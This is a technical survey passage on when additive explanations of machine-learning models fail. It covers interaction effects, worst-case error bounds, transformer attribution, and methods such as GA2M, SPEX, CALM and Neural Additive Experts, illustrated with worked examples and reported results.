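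Averaging over too few points makes such a function look more additive than it is. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated all the components of boards with three and seven active inputs, using between 100 and 1,000,000 sampled points for each average. Small samples produced spurious lower-order effects, which vanished for the three-input board when enough points were used. For seven inputs, the estimates reliably showed that a high-order interaction was present, but measuring it precisely would have required a prohibitive number of points.

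Fitted models can contain strong interactions that don't improve their accuracy. On four standard datasets, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, had a very high average interaction order and tended to be less accurate than an additive model. A poor additive fit to a model therefore doesn't imply that the data required interactions.

### An average curve that describes neither group

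Bicycle hire is a common example of an additive part that exists but misleads. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, a software package for drawing effect curves, trained a neural network to predict hourly rentals. On working days the network predicts two commuting peaks, and on other days a single leisure peak. Here is a small version with invented numbers, in which both kinds of day are equally common:

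| Hour | Working day | Day off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 480 | 150 | 315 |
| 13:00 | 180 | 600 | 390 |
| 18:00 | 540 | 450 | 495 |

The average rises steadily through the day, without the midday dip of working days or the midday peak of days off. At 13:00 an additive model with these main effects predicts 390 rentals on both kinds of day, which is 210 too many on a working day and 210 too few on a day off.

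Working and non-working days both average 400 rentals, so the partial dependence curve for "working day" is flat. An analyst who deletes inputs with flat curves would delete this one, and the model could then no longer separate commuters from leisure riders. An unused input always has a flat curve, but a flat curve guarantees that an input is unused only when the function is additive.

The real data show the same pattern. Hiabu and colleagues found no main effect of working day on rentals, but a strong interaction between working day and hour. Their main effect for hour has commuting peaks, so with real weights the average curve looks more like a working day than it does in the invented table, and it is most misleading about weekends. Accumulated local effects don't solve the problem either. According to *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), the global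 curve for hour in a random forest for the same task does not show the interaction.

Together, one curve per input reproduced 70.3% of the variance of the network that Gkolemis and colleagues trained. They built the curves by averaging, not by minimising the error of the sum, so the network's additive share may be higher. But even a good overall figure wouldn't make the hour curve correct for Sundays. (Drawing separate curves for the two kinds of day is the obvious remedy.)

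### How large the worst error must be

Even when an additive approximation is good on average, its largest error can matter, for instance when a bank uses the approximation to justify individual decisions. For functions of two inputs, mathematicians can calculate the smallest possible value of that error. Diliberto and Straus introduced the main tool for this calculation in 1951, and Vladimir Arnold named it the "lightning bolt".

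A closed bolt is a path of points in the plane that alternates horizontal and vertical steps and returns to its start after an even number of steps. We number the points in order, add the function's values at the odd-numbered points, subtract its values at the even-numbered points, and divide by the number of points. The result is zero for an additive function g(x₁) + h(x₂), because h cancels between the two ends of each horizontal step, which share the same x₂, and g cancels between the two ends of each vertical step, which share the same x₁.

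Let r be the result for a function f, and let u be any additive function. Since u contributes nothing, the error f − u also gives r. An average of errors with alternating signs can't be larger than the largest error, so

max |f − u| ≥ |r| for every additive u.

The shortest useful bolt is a rectangle, for which r is the four-point test divided by four. For x₁x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1, the corners of the square give (1 − 0 − 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4, so every additive function is wrong by at least 1/4 somewhere on the square. The best least-squares approximation for uniform inputs, x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, attains this bound. Its error is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), which is largest in size at the corners, where it equals ±1/4. The root mean square error is only 1/12.

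In the price table where the value of floor space depends on location, the four-point test gave 160 thousand euros, so r is 40 thousand euros. The least-squares approximation was wrong by that amount in each corner, and no additive pricing rule has a smaller worst error.

Least squares doesn't always minimise the worst error, because it gives little weight to rare cases. For logical AND, the smallest worst error an additive fit can have is 1/4, and least squares attains it when all four cells have equal weight. With 70% of cases at (0, 0) and 10% in each other cell, the least-squares fit is wrong by 0.318 in each of the three rarer cells.

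An analyst who wants to minimize the worst error can use the *levelling algorithm* of Diliberto and Straus. It works like backfitting, but subtracts the midpoint between the largest and smallest remainders instead of the average. For x₁x₂, the values at a fixed x₁ run from 0 to x₁, so the first step subtracts x₁/2. The remainder is x₁(x₂ − 1/2), whose midpoint at a fixed x₂ is (x₂ − 1/2)/2. Subtracting that leaves (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), so one round reaches the optimum. Asgarova and Ismailov (2016), in *On the Diliberto-Straus algorithm for the uniform approximation*, prove that the largest remainder converges to the smallest possible worst error on a wider class of domains than rectangles, under some technical conditions.

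Rectangles are not always enough to find the exact value. Consider this table:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a₃ | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The best rectangle gives a lower bound of 3/4 on the worst error of any additive function. A path of six points that visits every nonzero cell, with the function's values alternating between 1 and −1, raises the bound to 1, and the constant function 0 achieves it. Asgarova and Ismailov (2024) prove in *A note on the approximation by a sum of two algebras* that the largest |r| over all closed bolts equals the smallest possible worst error whenever a best approximation exists. For a continuous function on a rectangle, one always exists.

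They also prove a result that applies directly to a fitted surrogate. Suppose its errors at the corners of a rectangle, taken in order, are +30, −25, +40 and −28. Because the signs alternate, every additive function has a worst error of at least 25, the smallest of the four sizes. For closed bolts such as this rectangle, their proof gives a stronger bound, the average size, which is 30.75 here. If the errors alternate between plus and minus the surrogate's largest error, the surrogate is optimal. Asgarova, Huseynli and Ismailov (2022), in *A Chebyshev type alternation theorem for best approximation*, prove that this condition is also necessary if infinitely long bolts are included.

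The exact theory covers only two inputs, or two groups of inputs. Asgarova and colleagues know of no suitable replacement for bolts when there are three or more summands. The rectangle bound still holds for any number of inputs, and is found by varying two of them, fixing the rest, and dividing the four-point result by four. For parity the bound is 1/2, so no sum of curves has a smaller worst-case error than the best constant.

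### Repeated words in a transformer

For language models, an additive explanation gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weight and adds the weights up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a simplified transformer can't compute such a sum for texts of varying length. The proof for one layer compares texts that repeat a single token, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect":

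1. Attention computes a score for each token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. In a text of k identical tokens, all scores are equal, so each token gets the weight 1/k.
3. The weighted average of k identical vectors is that vector, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the network receives only this average and the token's own vector, so its output is the same for every k.
5. In an additive model, the second "perfect" must change the output by its weight. This contradicts step 4 unless the weight is zero.

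With more layers, all positions still share the same vector after each layer, so the same argument applies to each one. The only additive functions left are constants and functions of the first token alone. The theorem covers BERT-style encoders, where each token can attend to all others, and GPT-2-style decoders, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It holds for any number of attention heads and layers.

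The proof does not cover these models as people use them, because it leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, and treats the special marker at the start of BERT's input as an ordinary token. If the marker is distinct, step 4 fails. When attention is equal over the marker and k tokens, the marker's share is 1/(k + 1) and the average weight is the total divided by k + 1, so dividing the average by the marker's share recovers the total. This division needs only two numbers, which counters Leemann and colleagues' argument that a realistic network can't undo the averaging because there are far too many possible texts.

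When all texts have the same length, the network can also compute the sum by multiplying the average by that length. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 87.3% additive share that Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured for prompts with a fixed set of slots.

The case against additive explanations of real transformers depends on experiments. Leemann and colleagues generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten words, each with a weight between −1.5 and 1.5. They drew each text's label at random, with log-odds equal to the sum of its words' weights. After training unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on these texts, they tested them on repetitions of "perfect", whose weight is 1.5. The correct log-odds rise by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers. Ordinary fully connected networks followed the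 rise fairly well.

Long runs of one word hardly ever occur in the training texts, so this test partly measures extrapolation. On texts like the training texts, a linear surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.20 to 0.51 across twelve transformers. The true log-odds have a variance of about 5.6 in these data. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear surrogate fails to explain less than a tenth of their variance. A more flexible additive surrogate, with a separate weight for each word at each position, did worse than the linear one. It includes the linear model as a special case, so its larger error must come from the way it was fitted.

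### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that copies the averaging. Their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and predicts the log-odds

F = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

In SLALOM, a token's value is the output for that token on its own, and its importance determines how much it counts relative to other tokens. For example, a BERT model gave 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". To match the first two outputs, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05.

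On the synthetic texts, SLALOM's error was between 0.07 and 0.28, lower than the linear surrogate's for all twelve transformers. SLALOM does not account for word order or the meaning of phrases, and Leemann and colleagues advise against using it for models known to be linear.

Explanations usually concern one fixed text, and a linear surrogate may be accurate enough if it only has to predict the effect of removing a few words, since nearly any function is close to linear under small enough changes. How small the changes must be depends on the length of the text. Suppose a model averages the values of n equally important tokens, and a linear surrogate is exact when any one token is removed. When m tokens are removed together, the true change is (n − 1)/(n − m) times the predicted one. If 10 tokens are removed, this ratio is about 1.05 for a 200-token film review and 1.9 for a 20-token review.

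Leemann and colleagues tested local accuracy on real reviews by removing up to 10 tokens and predicting the change in the output. The version of SLALOM designed for this had up to 70% less squared error than the best linear method, so the linear explanations were less accurate even close to a single text. However, they fitted that version to texts with a few tokens removed, much like the test texts, and the fairest comparison would be with a linear surrogate fitted to the same texts. On another test, which uses only the ranking of the tokens, SHAP did as well as SLALOM. Additive scores seem adequate for finding the important words in a long text, but less so for predicting how much the output will change.

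### Explanations with one number per input

Surrogates for single predictions have the same trouble with interactions in ordinary tables. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explain a random forest's prediction that a two-year-old boy travelling in second class on the Titanic had a 96% chance of survival. They use Break Down, a method that fixes the inputs one at a time in a chosen order and records the change in the average prediction, in percentage points:

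| Order | Sex | Age | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | +81.2 | −6.6 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +26.6 | +48 |

Second class lowers the boy's chances when age and class are added in one order and raises them in the other. Together they add 74.6 points in either order, and the forest does not determine a single correct way to divide that total between them. SHAP, which averages over all orders, gives class +24 points. LIME, which fits a linear model to cases similar to the one in question, gives it −3, and its signs for age and sex also differ from SHAP's.

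To see how common this is, Gosiewska and Biecek used a version of Break Down that can report pairs of inputs as interactions. They explained 50 predictions of each of four models on 28 datasets, 5,600 in all. They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but their tables add up to 36%. In the tables, the share is 51% for random forests, 33% for boosted trees with two levels, and 46% for boosted trees with three.

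The fourth model, boosted trees with a single level, is additive, yet the method reported interactions in 15% of its explanations. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations in the data. Another cause may be the scale, because the trees are additive in log-odds but their features can interact when the output is converted to probabilities. Either way, some of the interactions reported for the other models may also be false. The benchmark therefore supports the weaker claim that additive explanations often omit something, but how often remains uncertain.

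Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, make a more general argument. Their main theorem has these premises:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, which is a reference case or a set of cases.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes between the baseline and the case, satisfy both conditions.
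- **A rich class of models.** The model may be any member of a class that can extend the behaviour near the case in many piecewise linear ways, as neural networks of moderate size can.
- **A wide baseline.** Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Under these premises, a user who sees only the attributions has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the output, or whether the output responds to the input at all.

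Suppose a model with one input has an average output of 300 and an output of 320 for the current case. Completeness makes the attribution +20. The output may be rising or falling at the current input value, because changes to the curve far from that value can keep the average at 300 in both cases. A model with one input is additive, so the theorem is not limited to models with interactions. The complete shape function would show whether the output is rising or falling here, but in a model with interactions even that curve may not.

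Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the same mistake as deleting "working day" because its curve is flat. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The guarantee fails in the worst case over all models in the class, but trained models may not reach that worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues grant that stronger assumptions about training or data could restore the guarantee, though they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that a linear summary of a highly non-linear model was never likely to work, and gives impossibility results for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and querying the model, many times if necessary. An analyst who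 can query the model has little reason to infer the answer from an attribution.

### Warning signs

An analyst can check for all of these failures without labels. The first step is to compute the surrogate's fidelity on new rows. If fidelity is low, the next step is to look at where the errors are.

Averaging the errors within the bins of one input reveals a poor fit but not an interaction. Interactions show up only in cells formed by two or more inputs. In the bicycle table, the average error is zero at 13:00 and zero on working days, but −210 at 13:00 on working days. Ten inputs with ten bins each give 45 pairs and 4,500 cells, so some averages may be large by chance, and the analyst should confirm the largest ones on new queries. Interactions among three or more inputs can also average to zero within these two-input cells, so it helps to compare the average squared error too.

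To check a particular curve, the analyst can vary its input across the full range for each of many cases and plot a separate curve for each case. If the function is additive in that input, the curves are all parallel. Gkolemis and colleagues measure the spread of these curves around the average curve in units of the output. For the hour of the day, the spread was 96 rentals, nearly as large as the variation of the average curve itself, which was 122. Computing partial dependence already produces the separate curves, so this check needs no further queries.

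A flat curve calls for the total Sobol' index, and the rectangle bound shows how much of the worst error no additive surrogate could remove. This is how the checks come out for three of the functions above, with uniform inputs:

| Check | Ten-bit parity | Bicycle table | x₁x₂ on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the best curves | 0% | 18% | 86% |
| Variance explained by one input's own curve | 0% (any bit) | 0% (kind of day) | 43% (either input) |
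| Total index of the same input | 100% | 82% | 57% |
| Lower bound on the worst error | 0.5 | 187.5 rentals | 0.25 |
| Range of the output | 0 to 1 | 150 to 600 rentals | 0 to 1 |

For text, a quick check is to repeat a word or a whole passage and see whether the log-odds grow in proportion.

Like partial dependence, several of these checks can create cases that never occur in practice. The corners of a four-point test should therefore be realistic cases, and the errors by cell should be computed from real rows wherever there are enough of them.

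## Adding interactions and splitting the input space

When such checks reveal an interaction, the analyst can add terms that depend on two or more inputs, or give an input several curves and state when each one applies. Both changes keep the original inputs, so the reader still deals with hours and floor areas, but the model is no longer strictly additive.

### Pair terms and how FAST ranks them

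On the scale of the link, a GA2M, the additive model with selected pair terms, has the form

c + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where the second sum runs over the selected pairs. Each pair term is a heat map. In the bicycle table, the curve for the hour and one heat map for hour and kind of day reproduce all six values exactly.

The difficulty is choosing the pairs. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, introduced the GA2M along with a quick ranking method, FAST:

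1. Fit an additive model and compute its residuals, the parts of the outcomes that it fails to predict.
2. For each pair, cut the range of both inputs in two, which gives four quadrants, and predict the average residual in each quadrant.
3. Try all combinations of cuts and record the smallest squared error.
4. Rank the pairs by this error, and fit full pair terms to the residuals for the best ones.

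In the bicycle table, the residuals on working days are +165 at 8:00, −210 at 13:00 and +45 at 18:00, and the signs are reversed on days off. The best cut separates 8:00 from the later hours and removes 56% of the squared error. This describes the interaction only crudely, but it is enough to rank the pair high on the list. The program uses running totals to score every cut without rereading the data. On a test function with 10,000 rows, FAST took about 10 seconds, most of it for the additive fit, while the most accurate of the other methods took almost a week.

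Splitting the input space into four quadrants can miss an interaction that changes direction several times. On an eight-by-eight chessboard pattern, the two inputs together account for all of the variance, but the best two cuts explain only 1/49 of it, or about 2%. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, a 2023 comparison of GA2M methods, reports simulations in which FAST missed true interactions and the models that relied on it lost accuracy.

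FAST also makes errors when the data are noisy or the inputs are correlated. With 100 inputs and 1,000 planted interactions, it needed about a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means every true pair ranks above every false one. When Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant input correlate strongly with a relevant one, FAST selected a false pair containing the irrelevant input. The term for that pair shrank quickly during fitting, so a false pair does less harm than a missed one.

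On ten real datasets, adding pair terms reduced the average error of the additive model by 16% in regression and 19% in classification, while random forests reduced it by 17% and 21%. But these GA2Ms had up to 1,000 pair terms, each with its own heat map, which is too many for a person to read. The choice of pairs also made little difference on a telecommunications dataset, where FAST's pairs cut the error from 21.6 to 10.6 and random pairs cut it to 11.4. That dataset has fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so 1,000 random pairs include most of the useful ones.

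### Screening interactions by querying a black box

FAST estimates interactions from noisy labels. An analyst who already has an accurate black box can query it instead, and Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, use such queries to discard interactions before fitting any terms. Their method relies on slopes. If an input interacts with nothing, the slope of the output with respect to that input is the same whatever the other inputs are. For a set of inputs u, the score is

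I(u) = E[Var(D_u f | x_u)],

where D_u f is the mixed derivative with respect to all inputs in u. The variance is over the other inputs, which the method draws independently of those in u. Choi and colleagues prove that this score is zero exactly when no larger set containing u has an interaction. One low score therefore removes a large number of candidates at once.

For f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which varies, so x₁ interacts with another input. The same is true of the other three inputs, so all six pairs remain candidates. The mixed derivative is 1 for the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) and 0 for the other four. These derivatives are all constant, so the method discards every triple. It then assigns a small neural network to each remaining term and fits the networks to the black box's outputs. The four empty pairs are still among those terms and have to be identified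 in the regression.

In general, a triple is a candidate only if all three of its pairs have high scores, and the same rule applies to larger sets. This saves a lot of work when few inputs interact, but none for ten-bit parity, because every smaller set of bits passes.

The estimated scores provably converge to the true function's scores as the black box approaches the true function, provided the true function is smooth enough. But the error bound weakens quickly as interactions involve more inputs. If the black box's largest squared error is about 0.0001, the bound on the squared error of the estimated derivative is about 0.01 for one input, 0.1 for a pair and 0.3 for a triple, ignoring constants. Another problem is the number of queries, which reaches 400 million for one pair on 10,000 rows if the method combines every row with every other. Many of those combinations may also be unrealistic.

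Choi and colleagues tested the screening on ten known functions by measuring the AUC, the probability that a true pair ranks above a false one. Meta-ANOVA averaged 0.92 without using a neural network's internal weights, and two methods that do use them averaged 0.95 and 0.96. On five real datasets, the resulting models were almost as accurate as the black boxes. For example, the squared error on California house prices was 0.165, compared with 0.164 for the black box. These figures measure accuracy on the labels, not how closely the models match the black boxes, although Choi and colleagues take them as evidence of a close approximation. Four of the five models also allowed terms with up to four inputs, and a heat map can't display a term with more than two.

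### Searching for interactions in long texts

A text of 1,000 words has more than eight trillion sets of five words, so even a quick score for each set would take too long. *SPEX* finds the important sets without listing the candidates. It replaces some of the words with a neutral marker, queries the model, and writes the output as a Fourier series over the masks:

output = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of words in T left visible).

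The sum runs over all sets T of words, and F(T) is the coefficient of T. This sum is the functional ANOVA for masks that keep each word with probability one half, because every term except the constant averages to zero over the two states, kept and removed, of any word in its set.

Suppose a review contains "never fails", and the model's score is +2 if both words are visible or both are hidden, and −2 if only one is visible. The coefficient of the pair is 2 and the coefficient of each single word is 0, so an additive explanation would give both words a weight of zero.

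The search works if the series is *sparse*, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. It borrows its method from the decoding of messages sent over noisy channels:

1. Draw eight random patterns of words and combine them in all possible ways, which gives 256 masks.
2. Query the model on these masks and apply a Fourier transform to the outputs. The result is 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many sets. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain exactly one of them.
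3. Switch certain words in all 256 masks from visible to hidden or the reverse, and repeat. A total changes sign if its large coefficient belongs to a set with an odd number of switched words.
4. Repeat with other switches. An error-correcting code determines which words to switch, so that the sign changes together identify the set even if a few of them are wrong.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search the remaining totals again.

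SPEX does this with three collections of random patterns, because two large coefficients that share a total in one collection usually fall into different totals in another. The number of queries grows slowly with the number of inputs. It is about 28,000 for 37 to 92 inputs and 43,000 for 974 to 1,992 inputs.

The table shows fidelity on new random masks, measured as the fraction of variance reproduced. The one-input column comes from a regression with one weight per input, so it roughly estimates the share of the variance over the masks that is additive. The model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the questions.

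| Text | One-input terms | SPEX | Coefficients kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
| Questions that need arithmetic, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |

Interactions improve the description in every row, but a large part of the output remains unexplained for the longest texts. These figures describe the model's behaviour on text with about half of the words masked, not on intact text.

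Some interactions are not sparse in this sense. If a model responds only when ten particular words are all present, the response has 1,024 small coefficients of equal size, and only one random mask in 1,024 triggers it. A parity of ten words is sparse, with one large coefficient, but the standard settings of SPEX could miss it because they guarantee recovery only for sets of up to five words.

*ProxySPEX* reaches the same fidelity with about a tenth of the queries. It queries the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. Keeping about 200 coefficients is enough. Trees are efficient here because large interactions tend to build on smaller ones. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one word from a large interaction also had coefficients among the largest. The invented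 "never fails" example lacks this structure. Neither word changes the average score by itself, so neither gives a useful first split to a tree that grows one split at a time.

The same search works on tabular models, as Jia and colleagues showed with TabDistill.

### Several curves for one input

Some interactions can be described by splitting the input space, without a heat map. For example, x₁ · sign(x₂), with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1], has an additive share of zero. But it equals x₁ where x₂ is positive and −x₁ where x₂ is negative, so two straight lines and one condition describe it completely.

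The product x₁x₂ is harder to handle by splitting. If we divide the range of x₂ into k equal strips and fit a separate line for x₁ in each, the lines leave 1/k² of the variance unexplained. Two lines leave 25% unexplained, and four leave about 6%. Splitting therefore works best when the effect of x₁ switches at a threshold in x₂, and needs more curves when the effect changes gradually.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds a predictive model from such curves, the *Conditionally Additive Local Model* (CALM). Its prediction is

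c + Σⱼ fⱼ^(r)(xⱼ),

where the region r depends on the inputs other than xⱼ. In a model of bicycle hire, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8:00 the first adds 246 rentals and the second subtracts 122.

The conditions come from a black box:

1. Train an accurate model, by default boosted trees.
2. For each input, draw the black box's curve for every case and measure how much the curves differ. Split the cases on the value of another input so that the curves within each part become as similar as possible. Two levels of splits give at most four curves.
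3. Add the splits for one input at a time, as long as they raise the fidelity to the black box by at least one percentage point. This removes duplicates, because an interaction between two inputs makes the curves of both vary.
4. Fit the final curves to the original labels, each on the cases in its own region.

After step 3, the analyst already has a surrogate with conditional curves. Step 4 turns it into a separate predictor, which may no longer behave like the black box.

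Across 24 datasets, CALM was more accurate than an additive Explainable Boosting Machine on 11 and level with it on 13, where "level" means that the difference was within the variation between test folds. Compared with the version that has pair terms (a GA2M), CALM was more accurate on one dataset, level on 12 and less accurate on 11, so the abstract's description of its accuracy as broadly comparable to GA2Ms is generous. CALM was simpler, though, with about eight extra curves on average compared with about 15 heat maps for the GA2M. On the regression datasets where boosted trees beat the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap, or 49% with a third level of splits.

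Conditional curves can also capture interactions that pair terms cannot. In one simulation, the signs of two inputs determined which of four waves described the effect of a third input. The additive model explained 48% of the variance, the GA2M 71% and CALM 99%. The simulated function has exactly the form that CALM assumes, so the result shows that CALM can represent such functions but doesn't show how often they occur.

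The search for conditions can fail even when suitable conditions exist. In three-bit parity, the other two bits together determine whether the first bit's effect is positive or negative. Splitting on either one alone leaves half the curves in each region rising and half falling, so the search stops immediately, even though splitting on one and then the other would describe the function exactly.

### A dial between additive and flexible

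In CALM the curve changes abruptly at a threshold, whereas *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) blends curves gradually. Each input has several small neural networks, called experts, which each turn the input's value into a possible contribution. A gate takes all the inputs and assigns each input's experts weights that add up to 1. The weighted average is the input's contribution, and the prediction is the sum of the contributions plus a constant. For x₁ · sign(x₂), two of x₁'s experts could return x₁ and −x₁, with the gate selecting between them by the sign of x₂.

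The training penalty λ times the variance among each input's experts controls how additive the model stays. With a very large λ, all experts for an input agree, so the gate has no effect and the model is a GAM. Xiong and colleagues measure the result with an additivity score. For each input, they compute the fraction of its contribution's variance that the input's own value explains, and then average over the inputs. On California house prices, they found:

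| λ | Additivity score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

For comparison, the best ordinary additive model had an error of 0.558, the best GA2M 0.476 and boosted trees 0.443. Neural Additive Experts come close to the boosted trees, but only at settings where the contributions depend heavily on other inputs. At λ = 100 they are less accurate than an ordinary additive model. An intermediate λ of 10 is more useful because it improves on the additive models while keeping most of each contribution tied to its own input.

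The additivity score can be higher than the additive share, the fraction of variance that an additive function can explain. In the two-expert version of x₁ · sign(x₂), the contribution of x₁ scores about 0, while the contribution of x₂ is constant and scores 1. The average score is about 0.5, but the additive share is 0.

### Heat maps, conditions and lists

In a GA2M, the effect of an input may be spread over many charts. The bicycle model had one curve and seven heat maps involving the hour, and a reader has to combine all eight to learn what changing the hour does. The split between curves and heat maps is also ambiguous until somebody purifies the terms. *BAM* (2026) simplifies the heat maps by restricting each pair term to an ellipse, whose geometry the reader can take directly from the fitted parameters.

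With CALM, the reader finds the curve whose condition applies. Going from 8:00 to 10:00 lowers predicted rentals by 353 on working days and raises them by 134 on days off. In the GA2M, the same change usually lowers them by 257 to 430 on working days and raises them by 54 to 215 on days off. CALM is easier to read partly because it leaves out this variation, some of which may be real.

The curves are also easy to misread, because the hour determines which temperature curve applies, with a switch between 6:00 and 7:00. Crossing that boundary changes the prediction by the difference on the hour curve plus another 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the case. CALM marks such boundaries with dotted lines and arrows, and an input that interacts with many others has many marked boundaries.

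In a user study, 25 people answered questions about how predictions change with the hour. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the GA2M's charts. The study did not balance the order of the two formats or the datasets used with each, so practice or an easier dataset may explain part of the difference. Both scores are low, even though about half the participants described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning.

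Neural Additive Experts charts each input's contribution as a band from the lowest expert output to the highest. Every possible contribution lies inside the band, even for cases unlike the training data. For x₁ · sign(x₂), the band at x₁ = 1 runs from −1 to 1, and the reader has to examine the gate to learn which end applies, although Xiong and colleagues count one chart per input as the full explanation.

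SPEX returns a list of word sets with a number for each. The list is good for finding which parts of a text interact. In one 128-sentence example, its top three-sentence interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Using the list to predict an output is much harder, because the reader must check for every set whether an odd or even number of its words is visible. The list also applies to only one text, so each new text needs another search with tens of thousands of queries.

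## Changing the scale, the coordinates or the depth

Pair terms and conditional curves describe an interaction in terms of the original inputs. Some interactions disappear if the analyst measures the output on another scale or combines the inputs into new ones. Others become simple once a second layer of curves acts on sums of the first layer's outputs. With these changes, a few curves can represent a function that has no additive part, but the curves may be harder to interpret.

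### A different scale for the output

The second price table, where floor area multiplies a local price per square metre, has interactions when prices are in euros, but taking logarithms removes them. The same holds for any product of positive factors. If a function has the form F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)) and F is increasing, applying the inverse of F to the output leaves a plain sum. For example, squaring √(x₁² + x₂²) leaves x₁² + x₂². A GAM's link function also changes the scale in this way, but the analyst chooses the link in advance, whereas the right scale for a black box may be unknown.

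Some interactions can't be removed by any increasing change of the output scale. In a sum, a given change in one input moves the output in the same direction whatever the other inputs are, and an increasing scale preserves that direction. In the bicycle table, going from 8:00 to 13:00 lowers rentals from 480 to 180 on working days but raises them from 150 to 600 on days off, so no increasing scale makes the table additive. The product x₁x₂ on [−1, 1] can't be made additive this way for the same reason.

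### New coordinates

That product does become additive in other coordinates, because

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4.

The product of two inputs is u²/4 − v²/4, where u is their sum and v is their difference. On [−1, 1], the product's additive share is 0 in the original inputs and 1 in u and v.

Changing from x₁ and x₂ to u and v combines a 45-degree rotation with a stretch. Every quadratic function becomes additive under some rotation, because its second derivatives form a constant symmetric matrix and some rotation makes any symmetric matrix diagonal. The mixed derivatives are then zero, which is Friedman's condition for additivity.

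For other functions the matrix changes from point to point, and a single rotation usually can't make all the matrices diagonal. Ba, in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, therefore looks for the rotation that leaves the fewest interactions:

1. Remove the directions along which the function is constant.
2. Separate the remaining directions into groups that don't interact with each other.
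3. Search for a rotation that makes as many of the remaining mixed derivatives as possible zero.

Ba tested the method on two functions of seven inputs, rotated so that all 21 pairs of inputs interacted. In the right coordinates, the first function had three interacting pairs, and the method recovered a description with three. The second had five, and the method's description had six.

The search in the third step quickly gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. From random starting points, the better of two optimisers reached the best possible result in all 100 two-dimensional test problems but in only 71 of 100 five-dimensional ones. Starting from the best point on a coarse grid of rotations raised this to 93. Finer grids solved every noise-free problem in three and four dimensions, but Ba reports no results for them in five dimensions, where the number of grid points becomes enormous.

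### Testing a fitted network for hidden sums

An analyst who has only data can't run the four-point test directly, because a table rarely contains all four corners of a rectangle. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, solve this by training a neural network on the data and querying the network instead. Their aim is symbolic regression, and a function that splits into parts is much easier to turn into a formula. For two inputs, their test for additivity computes

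Δ(x₁, x₂) = |f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, c₂) − f(c₁, x₂) + f(c₁, c₂)| / f_rms,

where c₁ and c₂ are the average inputs and f_rms is the root mean square of the output. This is the four-point test with a fixed reference point. The function passes if the root mean square of Δ over the data is less than ten times the network's error on held-out data. To test for a product, the method replaces adding and subtracting with multiplying and dividing. With more inputs, it tries every way of dividing them into two groups, which makes 511 divisions for ten inputs.

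The networks had errors between 0.001% and 0.1% of the output's typical size. The threshold can therefore be as high as 1%, and the test misses interactions smaller than that.

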